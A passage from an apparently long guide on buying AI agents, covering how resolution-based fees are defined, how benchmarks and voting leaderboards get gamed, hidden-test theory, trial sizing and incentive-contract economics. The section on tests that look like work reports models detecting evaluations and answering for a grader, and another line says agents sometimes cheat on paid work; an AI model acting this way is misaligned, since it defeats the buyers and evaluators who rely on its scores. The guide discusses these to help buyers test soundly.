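The new tiers also changed Zendesk's headline number, the automated resolution rate. *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) gives the old and new formulas. Let *V* be the number of verified resolutions, *C* the number of contained ones, *E* the number of conversations that went to a human after the agent had helped, and *U* the number in which the agent offered only small talk or system replies. Before May 18, the rate was *V* / (*U* + *E* + *C* + *V*). Since then, it has been (*C* + *V*) / (*U* + *E* + *C* + *V*).

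For 1,000 conversations with *U* = 100, *E* = 300, *C* = 150 and *V* = 450, the old rate is 45% and the new one is 60%, though no customer got better service. Zendesk warned buyers that the rate might rise, and it still bills only for verified resolutions. But the headline rate now includes conversations that failed Zendesk's own check, and a manager who had promised to reach 55% would have met the target through the change in definition alone. Because of changes like this and HubSpot's, a contract should include the full text of the definition instead of referring to a number on the supplier's dashboard.

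### Writing a definition

A large buyer can negotiate the suppliers' definitions. Suppose an online furniture store wants an AI agent to handle late and missing deliveries, and the supplier proposes to charge for every conversation that ends without a human employee stepping in.

The store should first define the outcome as the customer having the furniture, a replacement or a refund, without mentioning the AI or the conversation. The store can then check this outcome against records it already controls. The delivery company logs when a parcel arrives, and the store's payment system shows refunds.

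Next, the store lists ways the supplier could meet the proposed metric while the customer still has no sofa. Its support staff are good people to ask because they know how annoyed customers behave. The customer might give up, or phone instead. The agent might send a generic link, or message people who never asked for anything. In another of Zendesk's examples of a false resolution, a shop's agent offers help with sizes and the customer does not respond. An employee might quietly fix the problem after the agent has failed. The list should also cover results that please the customer at the store's expense, such as a full refund for a sofa that is one day late.

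Each item on the list then needs an exclusion or some other safeguard. The store also has to set a reopening period, the time during which a further contact cancels the fee. It can base this on its own history. If 95% of the customers who contacted it again about a delivery did so within 14 days, then 14 days is a sensible choice. A longer period catches few extra failures and makes the supplier wait for its money. The definition might now read:

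> The supplier earns one fee per delivery when a customer has asked about a late or missing order and, within 14 days, the store's records show that the order arrived or that the store issued a replacement or refund. The supplier earns no fee if an employee had to act on the order, or if the customer contacted the store again about the same delivery, by any channel, during those 14 days.

Some late sofas would have arrived without any help from the agent, and better wording can't remove those cases.

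The supplier may object that the store's definition is too complicated. Raje told Martin that Salesforce uses fixed rules to minimize disputes, and that it can provide transcripts to show it applied them correctly. That is an advantage, because both sides can easily check a simple rule. But a transcript of a customer saying nothing for two hours only shows whether Salesforce followed its rule. The store's definition takes more effort to apply, though most of that effort is matching order numbers across systems.

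Companion measures are numbers that must not get worse while the metric that determines payment improves. They cover harms that are hard to write into an exclusion. For the furniture store, they could include the average refund per late order, which will rise if the agent gives away too much money; the time it takes a customer to reach a person, which should rise if the agent keeps people away from staff; and the share of all customers who contact the store twice. The store needs to record each measure for a few months before the agent starts, then agree with the supplier on how much change will trigger a review.

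Customer ratings are a useful addition, and HubSpot already reports visitor feedback next to its resolution rate. But ratings may miss people who gave up and left before the survey. The store can reduce this problem by sending its own survey a week later to a random sample of everyone who contacted it.

### Testing the wording on past cases

Before signing, the store should apply the definition to real cases whose outcomes it can check. It might use 300 delivery conversations from a trial two months earlier. Two employees, working separately, mark each conversation as billable or not using only the definition's wording. A third checks the records to find out what happened to each customer. Where the first two disagree, the wording is probably vague.

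Suppose an early draft excluded cases only when the customer made contact again by chat. It counts 180 of the 300 cases, but the records show that only 135 of those were solved, so a $1 fee really costs $1.33 per solved case. The store finds that the customer had phoned in 30 of the 45 wrongly counted cases. It adds phone calls to the exclusion, which removes those 30 along with six solved cases in which the customer had called about something else. Of the 144 cases that remain, 129 were solved, so the real cost falls to $1.12. The supplier has lost six fees it deserved and may reasonably ask for a slightly higher price.

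A test of this kind can expose mistakes that neither side intended. In a comment on *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, a Zendesk customer reported that they had tried one of the company's features on about 100 real cases and that about 30% had not been resolved automatically. At the time, a case could count as resolved if the person seeking help opened a suggested article and nobody wrote anything for 72 hours. If the customer's staff took longer than that to reply, for instance over a weekend, the AI got credit for a case that a human then had to handle, so slower replies made the AI appear to perform better.

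Old cases come from a time when the supplier had no reason to exploit this particular wording, so a definition that works on them could still fail once payment depends on it.

### The same method for sales leads

Suppliers also sell AI agents that find or screen possible customers, known as leads. What these suppliers charge for varies even more than in customer service. HubSpot charges $1 for each lead that its agent recommends contacting. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) lists 400 credits, or $2 at list price, for each "lead worked". It does not define the term, which sounds more like a measure of activity than of results. Intercom's *Fin pricing* lists $9.99 for a prospect who meets the buyer's criteria and $0.99 for one who does not.

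For example, a payroll software company paying Fin's prices would want to count sales, but a sale may take months and depends heavily on the company's own salespeople. It would therefore settle for counting conversations with people who could plausibly buy. The supplier can meet this metric without providing such conversations if its agent accepts vague answers about budget, sends the same person twice or refers existing customers. The supplier earns an extra $9 for each borderline prospect the agent accepts, and a bad one may waste half an hour of a salesperson's time.

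The company can exclude existing customers and anyone who was in its sales database during the past year. In place of a reopening period, it can give its salespeople ten working days to reject a lead for one of a few listed reasons. The company could game this rule by rejecting good leads to avoid the fee and then selling to them anyway, so the contract should require the fee if a rejected lead buys within a year. Suitable companion measures are the share of leads who attend the first meeting and the number of prospects who complain about unwanted messages.

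Past cases can show how strict the criteria should be. Suppose the company had 400 inquiries last year, and 40 of them led to a sale. A loose definition would have qualified 150 inquiries, including 34 of the buyers. A strict one would have qualified 90, including 31 of the buyers. If each sales call costs $30 in staff time, the loose definition costs $6,246 in fees and calls, or about $184 per sale, and the strict one costs $3,906, or $126 per sale. The loose definition brings in three more sales at an extra cost of $780 each. Despite its higher average cost per sale, it is the better choice for a company that earns $2,000 from a typical customer, but not for one that earns $500.

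## Comparing models before buying

Once a buyer has defined the result it wants, the quickest way to make a shortlist of suppliers is to look up public scores. Some come from benchmarks, others from leaderboards where the public votes for the better of two answers. Developers can raise these scores in several ways that do little for the buyer. The scores can still rule out weak models, but a buyer needs its own test to choose among strong ones.

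### Leaked questions and faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of how well AI models write software. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a bug report and the project's code, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests it cannot see. OpenAI published the test in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites leaked answers and faulty tests as the reasons.

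The bug reports and their fixes are public, and many developers train models on the code collections that contain them. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce some of the fixes or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini could reproduce a fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's ID.

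Engineers also reviewed 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, out of 500, that an older model, o3, had not solved reliably. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. The rate for all 500 problems is probably lower, because these 138 gave o3 the most trouble, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that had never seen the answers is therefore unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

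OpenAI advised developers to report scores on SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice on July 8 after finding about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). A company that used SWE-bench Pro scores to compare coding assistants in the spring was following expert advice but relying on a bad test. Buyers who write their own tasks avoid most of the leaks, but they can easily make the same marking mistakes.

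### Training for the test

A developer can raise its model's score on a benchmark without seeing the questions. If it knows that the benchmark consists of multiple-choice chemistry questions, for example, it can train the model on thousands of similar ones. Researchers call this training on the test task. The model does get better at such questions, but a buyer may take the score as a sign of wider ability. If every developer trains for the same leaderboard, their models may also become more alike.

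In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, the best-known voting leaderboard. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks.

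Many benchmarks combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, so a developer may be able to reach first place by training for only some of them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses published scores from two benchmarks to calculate the smallest number of tasks each model would need to train on to rank first. It assumes that a developer could get a perfect score on any task by training on it. The table gives the median across models.

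| How the benchmark ranks models | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Beating each rival on at least half the tasks | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Average share of rivals beaten | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

An average is easy to rig because a large gain on one task can make up for small deficits on many. Suppose a model averages 70% over the 57 subjects and the leader averages 78%. The model is 57 × 8 = 456 points behind. If it scores 60% on each of its 12 weakest subjects, training on those alone can gain it up to 40 points on each, or 480 in all, which is enough to pass the leader. If models are ranked instead by the share of rivals they beat, a 40-point gain on a subject counts only for the rivals the model overtakes there.

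Models near the top need to train on fewer subjects to reach first place. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could do it by training on five subjects or fewer when models are ranked by average score, compared with one when they are ranked by the share of rivals they beat. These figures overstate how easy rigging is, because real training would rarely produce perfect scores and might harm performance elsewhere. When models are ranked by the share of rivals they beat, adding a third model can change the order of the other two. HELM, a widely used benchmark suite, switched from this method to averages in 2025 partly for that reason. A buyer can avoid choosing between the two methods by asking for the score on each task and weighting the tasks by how often they occur in its own work.

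### Picking the best of many scores

The earlier example of ten equally good suppliers showed that the winner of a trial tends to be lucky. The size of the error depends on the number of tasks and the number of candidates. If a model's true pass rate is *p* and the test has *n* tasks, chance gives the score a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a pass rate of 60% and 100 tasks, that is 4.9 percentage points. The best of ten such scores lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate:

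60 + 1.54 × 4.9 ≈ 67.5%.

| Equally good candidates | Winner's average score, 100 tasks | Winner's average score, 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 62.8% | 60.9% |
| 10 | 67.5% | 62.4% |
| 27 | 69.8% | 63.1% |

The candidates can also be versions of one model. The table includes 27 because Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested that many private versions on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Google tested ten there in early 2025. The site allowed developers to withdraw versions without publishing their scores.

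Arena shows a user two answers from unnamed models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength *R* and puts the chance that model A beats model B at

e^*R*<sub>A</sub> / (e^*R*<sub>A</sub> + e^*R*<sub>B</sub>).

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to see how much luck affected the scores. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

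LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. The first objection is correct but does not answer the criticism, because a developer that can submit many versions and show only one can choose a version that scored high by luck. Several of the people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized, but the experiment with identical copies does not depend on their judgment.

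A published score may also come from a different version of the model than the one a buyer gets. Meta took second place on the leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 that it had labeled "experimental", but many users assumed it was the same model that Meta released to the public. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen.

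#### What Arena has changed

Arena has since made it harder to benefit from a lucky score. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, from September 2025 it marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on the model after release. The new votes correct for luck, as a second trial would for the ten suppliers. Arena now also publishes a rank spread, the best and worst place a model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores. A buyer should treat two models with overlapping spreads as roughly tied.

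Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to a few versions at a time, such as three. Under the current rules, a developer can no longer keep a lucky score for long, but it can still pick the version that Arena's voters like best, which helps a buyer only if the buyer's customers have the same tastes.

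Newer Arena rankings are meant to measure work more directly. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, bases its rankings on signs such as retries and users' disapproval. In October, Arena added an index of failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims of completion. The same month, it changed how it scores agents' use of the command line, and many models changed rank. A buyer who quotes an Arena rank in a purchasing decision should record its date and how it was defined.

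#### Submitting copies

Publishing every score would not fully solve the problem. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer that openly enters several copies of the same model. Each copy gets a different random set of votes, so some rank higher by chance, and buyers notice the highest. The top models are close enough for this to matter, since the first-ranked model beat the twentieth in only 58% of votes.

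Hays and colleagues simulated new votes on Arena, treating its scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true quality. They then added one to five copies of each model in turn. Some models rose seven places or more with a single copy. The gains were larger on specialized leaderboards such as coding, where voters had compared each pair of models 30 times or fewer.

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each developer ranks its own models in advance. If a model then outscores any that its developer ranked above it, the leaderboard lowers its score to the lowest of theirs. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model, A and B, and ranks A first. If A scores 1,050 and B scores 1,070, B drops to 1,050. If the scores are reversed, nothing changes. Either way, the developer's best score is A's, so adding B gains the developer almost nothing. The researchers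 prove that this holds approximately when there are enough models and votes. The method works less well if a developer doesn't know which of its models is better, so they also propose a version that ignores the developer's ranking once the votes clearly separate two models.

### Rigging the votes

Outsiders can manipulate a voting leaderboard too. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models.

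The simplest way to game a leaderboard based on votes is to vote dishonestly. An attacker who wants to promote model A votes for it whenever it appears. In other matches, the attacker votes for the worse model to pull down A's stronger rivals. With up to 10,000 false votes, this method moved models up by as many as 15 places, and a slower one that calculated the best choice for each vote moved them up by as many as 20. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. The attacker has to identify the unnamed models from their answers. Fleisig and colleagues could do this with more than 80% precision for models whose weights are public, and less reliably for others.

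An attacker can also choose prompts that suit a model and then vote honestly. The model Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place when the researchers added matches in Hungarian, the language in which it did best against its rivals. Or the attacker can enter copies of another model that loses to the model being promoted but beats its competitors, which raised one model from 19th to 4th. Combining the two methods moved one model up 45 places.

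Fleisig and colleagues did not try any of this on the live site, and their results do not show that anyone has. They found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in line with the total number of votes. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so an attack that takes 2,000 votes in their data would take about 100,000 there. Arena also removes votes from users with unusual voting patterns. The smaller leaderboards for coding or search, which may matter more to a buyer with a particular job in mind, are closer in size to the set they tested.

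Proposed safeguards include verified accounts for voters, limits on skipping matches and equal weight for different groups of prompts. When tested, a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places.

### Hidden and random tests

A buyer can avoid most of these problems by keeping its test private. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, uses game theory to explain how a hidden test changes what a developer works on. The theory covers whole task types as well as leaked questions, so it applies even if nobody cheats.

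Suppose 50% of a furniture store's support work is about late deliveries, 30% is about damaged goods and 20% is about assembly. Let μ(*f*) be the share of task *f* in this workload, and let *f*(θ) be the score of model θ on that task. The store wants the model θ with the highest average score over its workload, Σ μ(*f*) *f*(θ).

If the store publishes a fixed test on deliveries and damaged goods, the supplier gains nothing from improving its answers about assembly, and adding more questions about deliveries does not change that. Truong and colleagues prove that if a fixed, published test leaves out any task, then for some workloads the supplier's best strategy does not produce the best model for the buyer.

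Now suppose the store announces that it will draw one task at random from a private collection. The supplier has to guess what the collection contains. If it gives task *f* probability π(*f*), its expected score is Σ π(*f*) *f*(θ), which is the store's goal with π in place of μ. It therefore does best by improving on every task that it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the store forgot. For example, a supplier that serves other furniture stores may prepare for assembly questions even though this store never wrote any.

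How well this works depends on the supplier's guess. Truong and colleagues prove that the buyer's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4*B* × TV(μ, π).

*B* is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the supplier expects 60% deliveries, 30% damaged goods and 10% assembly, the distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10. With scores from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.4, or 40 percentage points. This guarantee is loose, and at a distance of 0.25 or more it is uninformative, because the loss can never exceed *B* anyway. However, the loss falls to zero as the supplier's expectations approach the true mix of work. A buyer should therefore describe its workload honestly and keep only the individual cases hidden.

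A score on one random task is too noisy to rely on, so the buyer has to use several. The variance of the average score over *k* tasks is about σ²/*k*, where σ² is the variance of the scores between tasks. But the supplier learns more about the test from each task it sees. If it has seen *m* tasks out of |*F*| possible ones, Truong and colleagues' limit on the buyer's loss grows in proportion to *m*/(*m* + |*F*|). For a store that uses 100 of 10,000 possible cases each month, this fraction would reach 11% after a year and 38% after five. The store can slow or reverse the rise by finding out what the test has missed, for instance from customers' complaints, and adding those cases.

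Truong and colleagues simulated the game between evaluator and developer with data from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Eight skills mattered, but the evaluator's tasks covered only four. When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer's model stayed well below the best possible one, however many tasks there were. With a hidden test, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best.

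They also derive the number of tasks that balances noise against leakage. If the evaluator corrects a share ρ of its test in each round, the best number is

*k*\* = σρ|*F*| / (√(ρ|*F*|) − σ).

For pass-or-fail tasks with a 60% pass rate, the standard deviation σ is 0.49. With 10,000 possible tasks and 10% correction, the formula gives about 16 tasks per round, far too few to compare two suppliers. The formula suits a leaderboard that reveals tasks every round and can average its results over time. A buyer that runs one trial and withholds the tasks from suppliers until they are needed can use hundreds.

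The theory is also limited for buyers because it assumes that the developer shapes its model to suit the test, and Google will not retrain Gemini for one furniture store. But the company that sells the store a support agent might well spend a week writing instructions for the trial, and hidden cases give it a reason to write instructions that cover the whole job. However, outsiders cannot check a private test for mistakes, and in a public purchase a losing bidder may reasonably ask to see the cases afterwards.

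### Tests that look like work

A model may detect that it is being tested even when the questions are hidden. In one SWE-bench problem that OpenAI examined, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior". It recalled a setting from a later version of the software that the tests required but the bug report did not explicitly specify. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also describes more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated.

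A model that detects a test may answer more carefully than it would in normal use, or give answers suited to a grader instead of a customer. The buyer can make this less likely by using real messages with their spelling mistakes, realistic names and order numbers, and the same instructions as in normal service. The buyer can also run some cases twice, once in this form and once with an obvious label such as "evaluation case 14". A clear difference in the results would be reason to distrust the trial score.

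Some public tests come closer to real work than short questions do. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the finished work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

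This kind of score is more useful to a buyer because it covers a whole piece of work that somebody was willing to pay for, but it is still an average over other people's projects. A firm that buys product animations would learn more by giving each agent ten briefs from last year and asking an art director to compare the results with the animations the firm bought, without being told who made each one. The director should inspect the files closely, since agents sometimes cheat on paid work.

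### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose one agent solves 60% of cases and another 65%. A buyer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no more than a 5% chance of seeing one when the agents are equal. If each agent gets its own random set of cases, the number needed per agent is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470.

The two numbers in the first bracket are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so the number of cases rises quickly as the gap shrinks.

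A paired test, in which both agents get the same cases, usually needs far fewer cases because it removes the chance that one agent gets a harder set. Only the cases that exactly one agent solves can then separate the two. If *d* is the share of such cases, the buyer replaces the middle bracket with *d* − 0.05². Suppose the better agent alone solves 10% of the cases and the other alone solves 5%, so *d* is 0.15. The buyer then needs only about 460 cases. If the agents' successes were unrelated, *d* would be 0.47 and the buyer would need 1,470 again, but agents tend to fail on many of the same cases.

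### A trial before signing

The furniture store could apply all this to a choice among four suppliers as follows.

1. It draws 1,000 delivery conversations at random from the past three months, so that the mix matches its workload. It uses order records to decide what a correct outcome would have been in each. Two employees mark the same 50 cases separately, as they did to test the contract's wording.
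2. It gives the suppliers another 50 cases so that they can connect and adjust their systems. It tells them what share of the work each type of problem makes up, but hides the remaining 900 cases.
3. Each supplier names one version of its agent, with all its settings, before the trial begins. The contract will cover that version.
4. All four agents handle the same 300 hidden cases. Employees play the customers, using the original conversations as a guide, and mark the results without knowing which supplier they are dealing with. The suppliers learn only their total scores.
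5. The best two agents handle the other 600 cases, which neither has seen. The store uses these results alone to compare them and to forecast its costs, because the scores from the first round are likely to flatter the winners.
6. The store decides in advance what it will do if the result is too close to call. Choosing the cheaper agent is a sensible rule.

Suppose that, out of 600 cases, agent A solves 60 that B does not, and B solves 30 that A does not. A's score is then five percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about three points either way. If the agents were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 400 trials. If the split were 48 to 42, the gap would be one point, and the store should choose between them on price.

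The two rounds involve 2,400 conversations. At four minutes each, they take 160 hours of staff time, or $4,800 at $30 an hour. If the store has 5,000 delivery conversations a month, an agent that is five percentage points better solves 250 more of them. At $6 of staff time for each unsolved case, that saves $1,500 a month, so the trial pays for itself in a little over three months. A store with a tenth of the traffic would save only $150 a month. It should run a smaller trial, which can detect only large differences.

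An agent with a good average score can still make rare but disastrous mistakes. The store should therefore add a separate set of cases in which a mistake would be expensive, such as a stranger trying to redirect someone else's sofa, and reject any agent that fails more than an agreed number. An agent that passes all 50 of 50 such cases could still have a true failure rate as high as about 6%, so passing does not prove it safe.

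Employees who play customers may be more patient than real ones, so the store might also try the finalists on live conversations. Each customer would deal with only one agent, so the store would need the larger, unpaired sample of about 2,940 conversations in all, or 18 days of its traffic. The agents would have no artificial test to recognize, but the suppliers would know about the trial and could use a more expensive model or extra staff for those 18 days. The contract should therefore require suppliers to tell the store before they change the model or its settings, and the store should keep some cases unused so that it can repeat the test.

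## Writing the payment formula

After defining the result and choosing a supplier, the buyer has to decide how much of the fee should depend on the metric. That share can be larger the more closely the metric follows the outcome. If the metric is poor, a strong incentive can leave the buyer worse off than a flat fee would.

### How strongly to pay on an imperfect metric

Suppose the supplier of a support agent puts effort *e*<sub>1</sub> into solving customers' problems and effort *e*<sub>2</sub> into quickly passing customers the agent can't help to an employee. This effort costs the supplier (*e*<sub>1</sub>² + *e*<sub>2</sub>²)/2, so each extra unit on either task costs more than the last.

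The buyer gains *v*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub>, or *v*·*e* for short, where *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> are the efforts on the two tasks and *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are the values of a unit of each. The buyer cannot see the efforts, only a metric, *a*·*e*, which may weight them differently. The fee is a fixed sum plus *b* times the metric.

The supplier's profit, apart from the fixed sum, is *b*(*a*·*e*) − (*e*<sub>1</sub>² + *e*<sub>2</sub>²)/2. This is highest when

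*e*<sub>1</sub> = *ba*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> = *ba*<sub>2</sub>.

The surplus is the buyer's gain minus the supplier's cost, and the fee only divides it between them. With these efforts, and with |*a*|² standing for *a*<sub>1</sub>² + *a*<sub>2</sub>², the surplus is

*b*(*v*·*a*) − *b*²|*a*|²/2.

It is highest at the rate

*b* = *v*·*a* / |*a*|²,

where it equals (*v*·*a*)² / (2|*a*|²). A buyer that could direct the supplier's efforts itself would choose *e* = *v*, for a surplus of |*v*|²/2. The metric therefore achieves this share of the ideal surplus:

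(*v*·*a*)² / (|*v*|²|*a*|²) = cos²θ.

Here θ is the angle between *v* and *a* when both are drawn as arrows. A metric that points the same way as the buyer's interests yields the whole surplus, and one at right angles to them yields none of it. The table applies the formula to a buyer that values both tasks equally, so *v* = (1, 1).

| Metric | *a* | Best rate *b* | Efforts | Surplus | Share of ideal |
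|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards both tasks | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 100% |
| Ignores handoffs | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 50% |
| Falls with each handoff | (1, −0.5) | 0.4 | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.1 | 10% |

The negative effort in the last row means the supplier spends money making employees harder to reach. A buyer that overlooked this and paid a rate of 1 would get efforts of (1, −0.5), which are worth 0.5 and cost 0.625. It would do better with a flat fee, even though that buys no effort in this model. In general, the surplus falls to zero at twice the best rate and is negative above that.

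The best rate may also pay the supplier too much. With the second metric, a rate of 1 gives the supplier everything the buyer gains, so the buyer profits only if the supplier pays the buyer up front. If no supplier will do that, the buyer keeps the most by paying a rate of 0.5. It then gains 0.5 before paying a fee of 0.25.

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a metric by two properties, its distortion and its risk. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, follow Baker in using the angle θ to measure distortion. In their version the best rate is

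*b* = *v*·*a* / (|*a*|² + *r*σ²),

where *r* is the supplier's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the chance errors in the metric. If *r*σ² is 1, the best rate for the metric that ignores handoffs drops from 1 to 0.5. Chance errors largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, so a buyer of support agents should usually worry more about distortion.

A buyer could estimate the best rate from a trial in which the supplier tries many changes to its agent. If the changes are spread evenly over both tasks, *b* is the slope of the line that best predicts the buyer's gain from the metric, and cos²θ is the share of the variation in that gain that the metric explains. But this works only if the trial includes the changes the supplier would make for money, such as hiding the button for reaching a human.

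### When a flat fee is better

In the model above, paying more for one task does not reduce effort on the other. But a real supplier has a limited number of engineers, and an engineer who spends the week raising the resolution rate isn't checking the agent's answers against the buyer's policies.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom study the case where the buyer can measure one of the agent's tasks but not another. They assume the agent's cost depends on the total attention it gives to all its tasks, and that it will do some work without any incentive. Under a flat fee, the agent does not mind how it divides that work, so it can follow the buyer's wishes. If the buyer pays anything for the measured task, the agent moves all its attention there. They prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best linear contract pays only a fixed sum, even if the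 agent is indifferent to risk.

They use the result to explain why contracts for home renovation rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can measure lateness but not care or attention to detail. Commercial construction contracts often do reward finishing on time, because the work is more standardized and the buyer can specify and check its quality.

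Most cases lie between these extremes. If each unit of measured effort displaces *k* units of unmeasured effort that the supplier would otherwise have made, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, without its allowance for risk, gives a best rate of

*v*<sub>1</sub> − *kv*<sub>2</sub>.

If both tasks are worth 1, the buyer should pay a rate of 0.5 when a unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of effort on the other task, and zero when it displaces a full unit. If work on one task makes the other easier, *k* is negative and the buyer should pay more than 1.

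The argument for a flat fee depends on the supplier having some other reason to do good work, such as wanting the contract renewed. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that such indirect incentives can also distort behavior. Teachers may teach to the test even without a bonus if good scores lead to a raise later. Likewise, a flat-fee supplier has a reason to game the resolution rate if the buyer will check it when the contract ends. And if the buyer demands more after a good year, the supplier has a reason to hold back.

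A buyer can also divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it should put easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, then tie pay strongly to results only in the first. The furniture store could pay an AI supplier per result for tracking parcels and leave complaints to salaried staff. A buyer could also choose a supplier that already cares about what the metric misses. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that a company may gain from appointing a manager who is biased toward the badly measured goal, because it can then tie the manager's pay more strongly to the well-measured one.

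Some evidence suggests that companies behave as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics companies that used their own sales staff in some districts and independent representatives in others. Difficulty measuring each person's sales was the best predictor that a company would use its own staff, whose pay typically depends less on results.

### What each formula rewards

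Two contracts can cost the same in an ordinary month but give the supplier very different incentives, because those incentives depend on how much one more result would earn. The table again uses the retailer with 1,000 conversations a month, and each contract pays $720 for 600 resolutions. The middle columns show how much the supplier's expected fee rises if it improves its agent enough to resolve one more conversation a month on average, allowing for chance variation in the monthly count.

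| Formula | Agent averages 500 | Averages 600 | Averages 700 | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the staff cost saved, at $6 per resolution | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.20 | Exaggerate the savings |
| $1.20 per success | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.20 | Take easy cases, split one case into two |
| $720 if there are at least 600 | $0.00 | $18.50 | $0.00 | Move results between months, gamble |
| Nothing for the first 500, then $7.20 each | $3.60 | $7.20 | $7.20 | Save up results for one good month |
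| $1.20 each, capped at $720 | $1.20 | $0.60 | $0.00 | Delay results until next month |

A *linear fee* pays a constant share of the value the buyer receives. *Pay per success* is linear in the number of successes but ignores their value, so the supplier has no reason to prefer a customer with a missing sofa to one with a missing screw. The supplier also gives up early on hard cases. If another attempt costs 40 cents and the supplier earns $1.20 per success, it will try again only when the chance of success is above one in three.

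An *all-or-nothing bonus* concentrates the whole incentive around a single threshold. Rasmusen (2007), in notes on a survey by the economist Robert Gibbons, writes that even a simple step can often do much better than a linear contract. But the supplier can watch the count during the month. If it has 600 resolutions by the 20th, it can relax, and if it has 400, it may as well give up. The American job centers similarly adjusted their case closures depending on how far they were from the standard.

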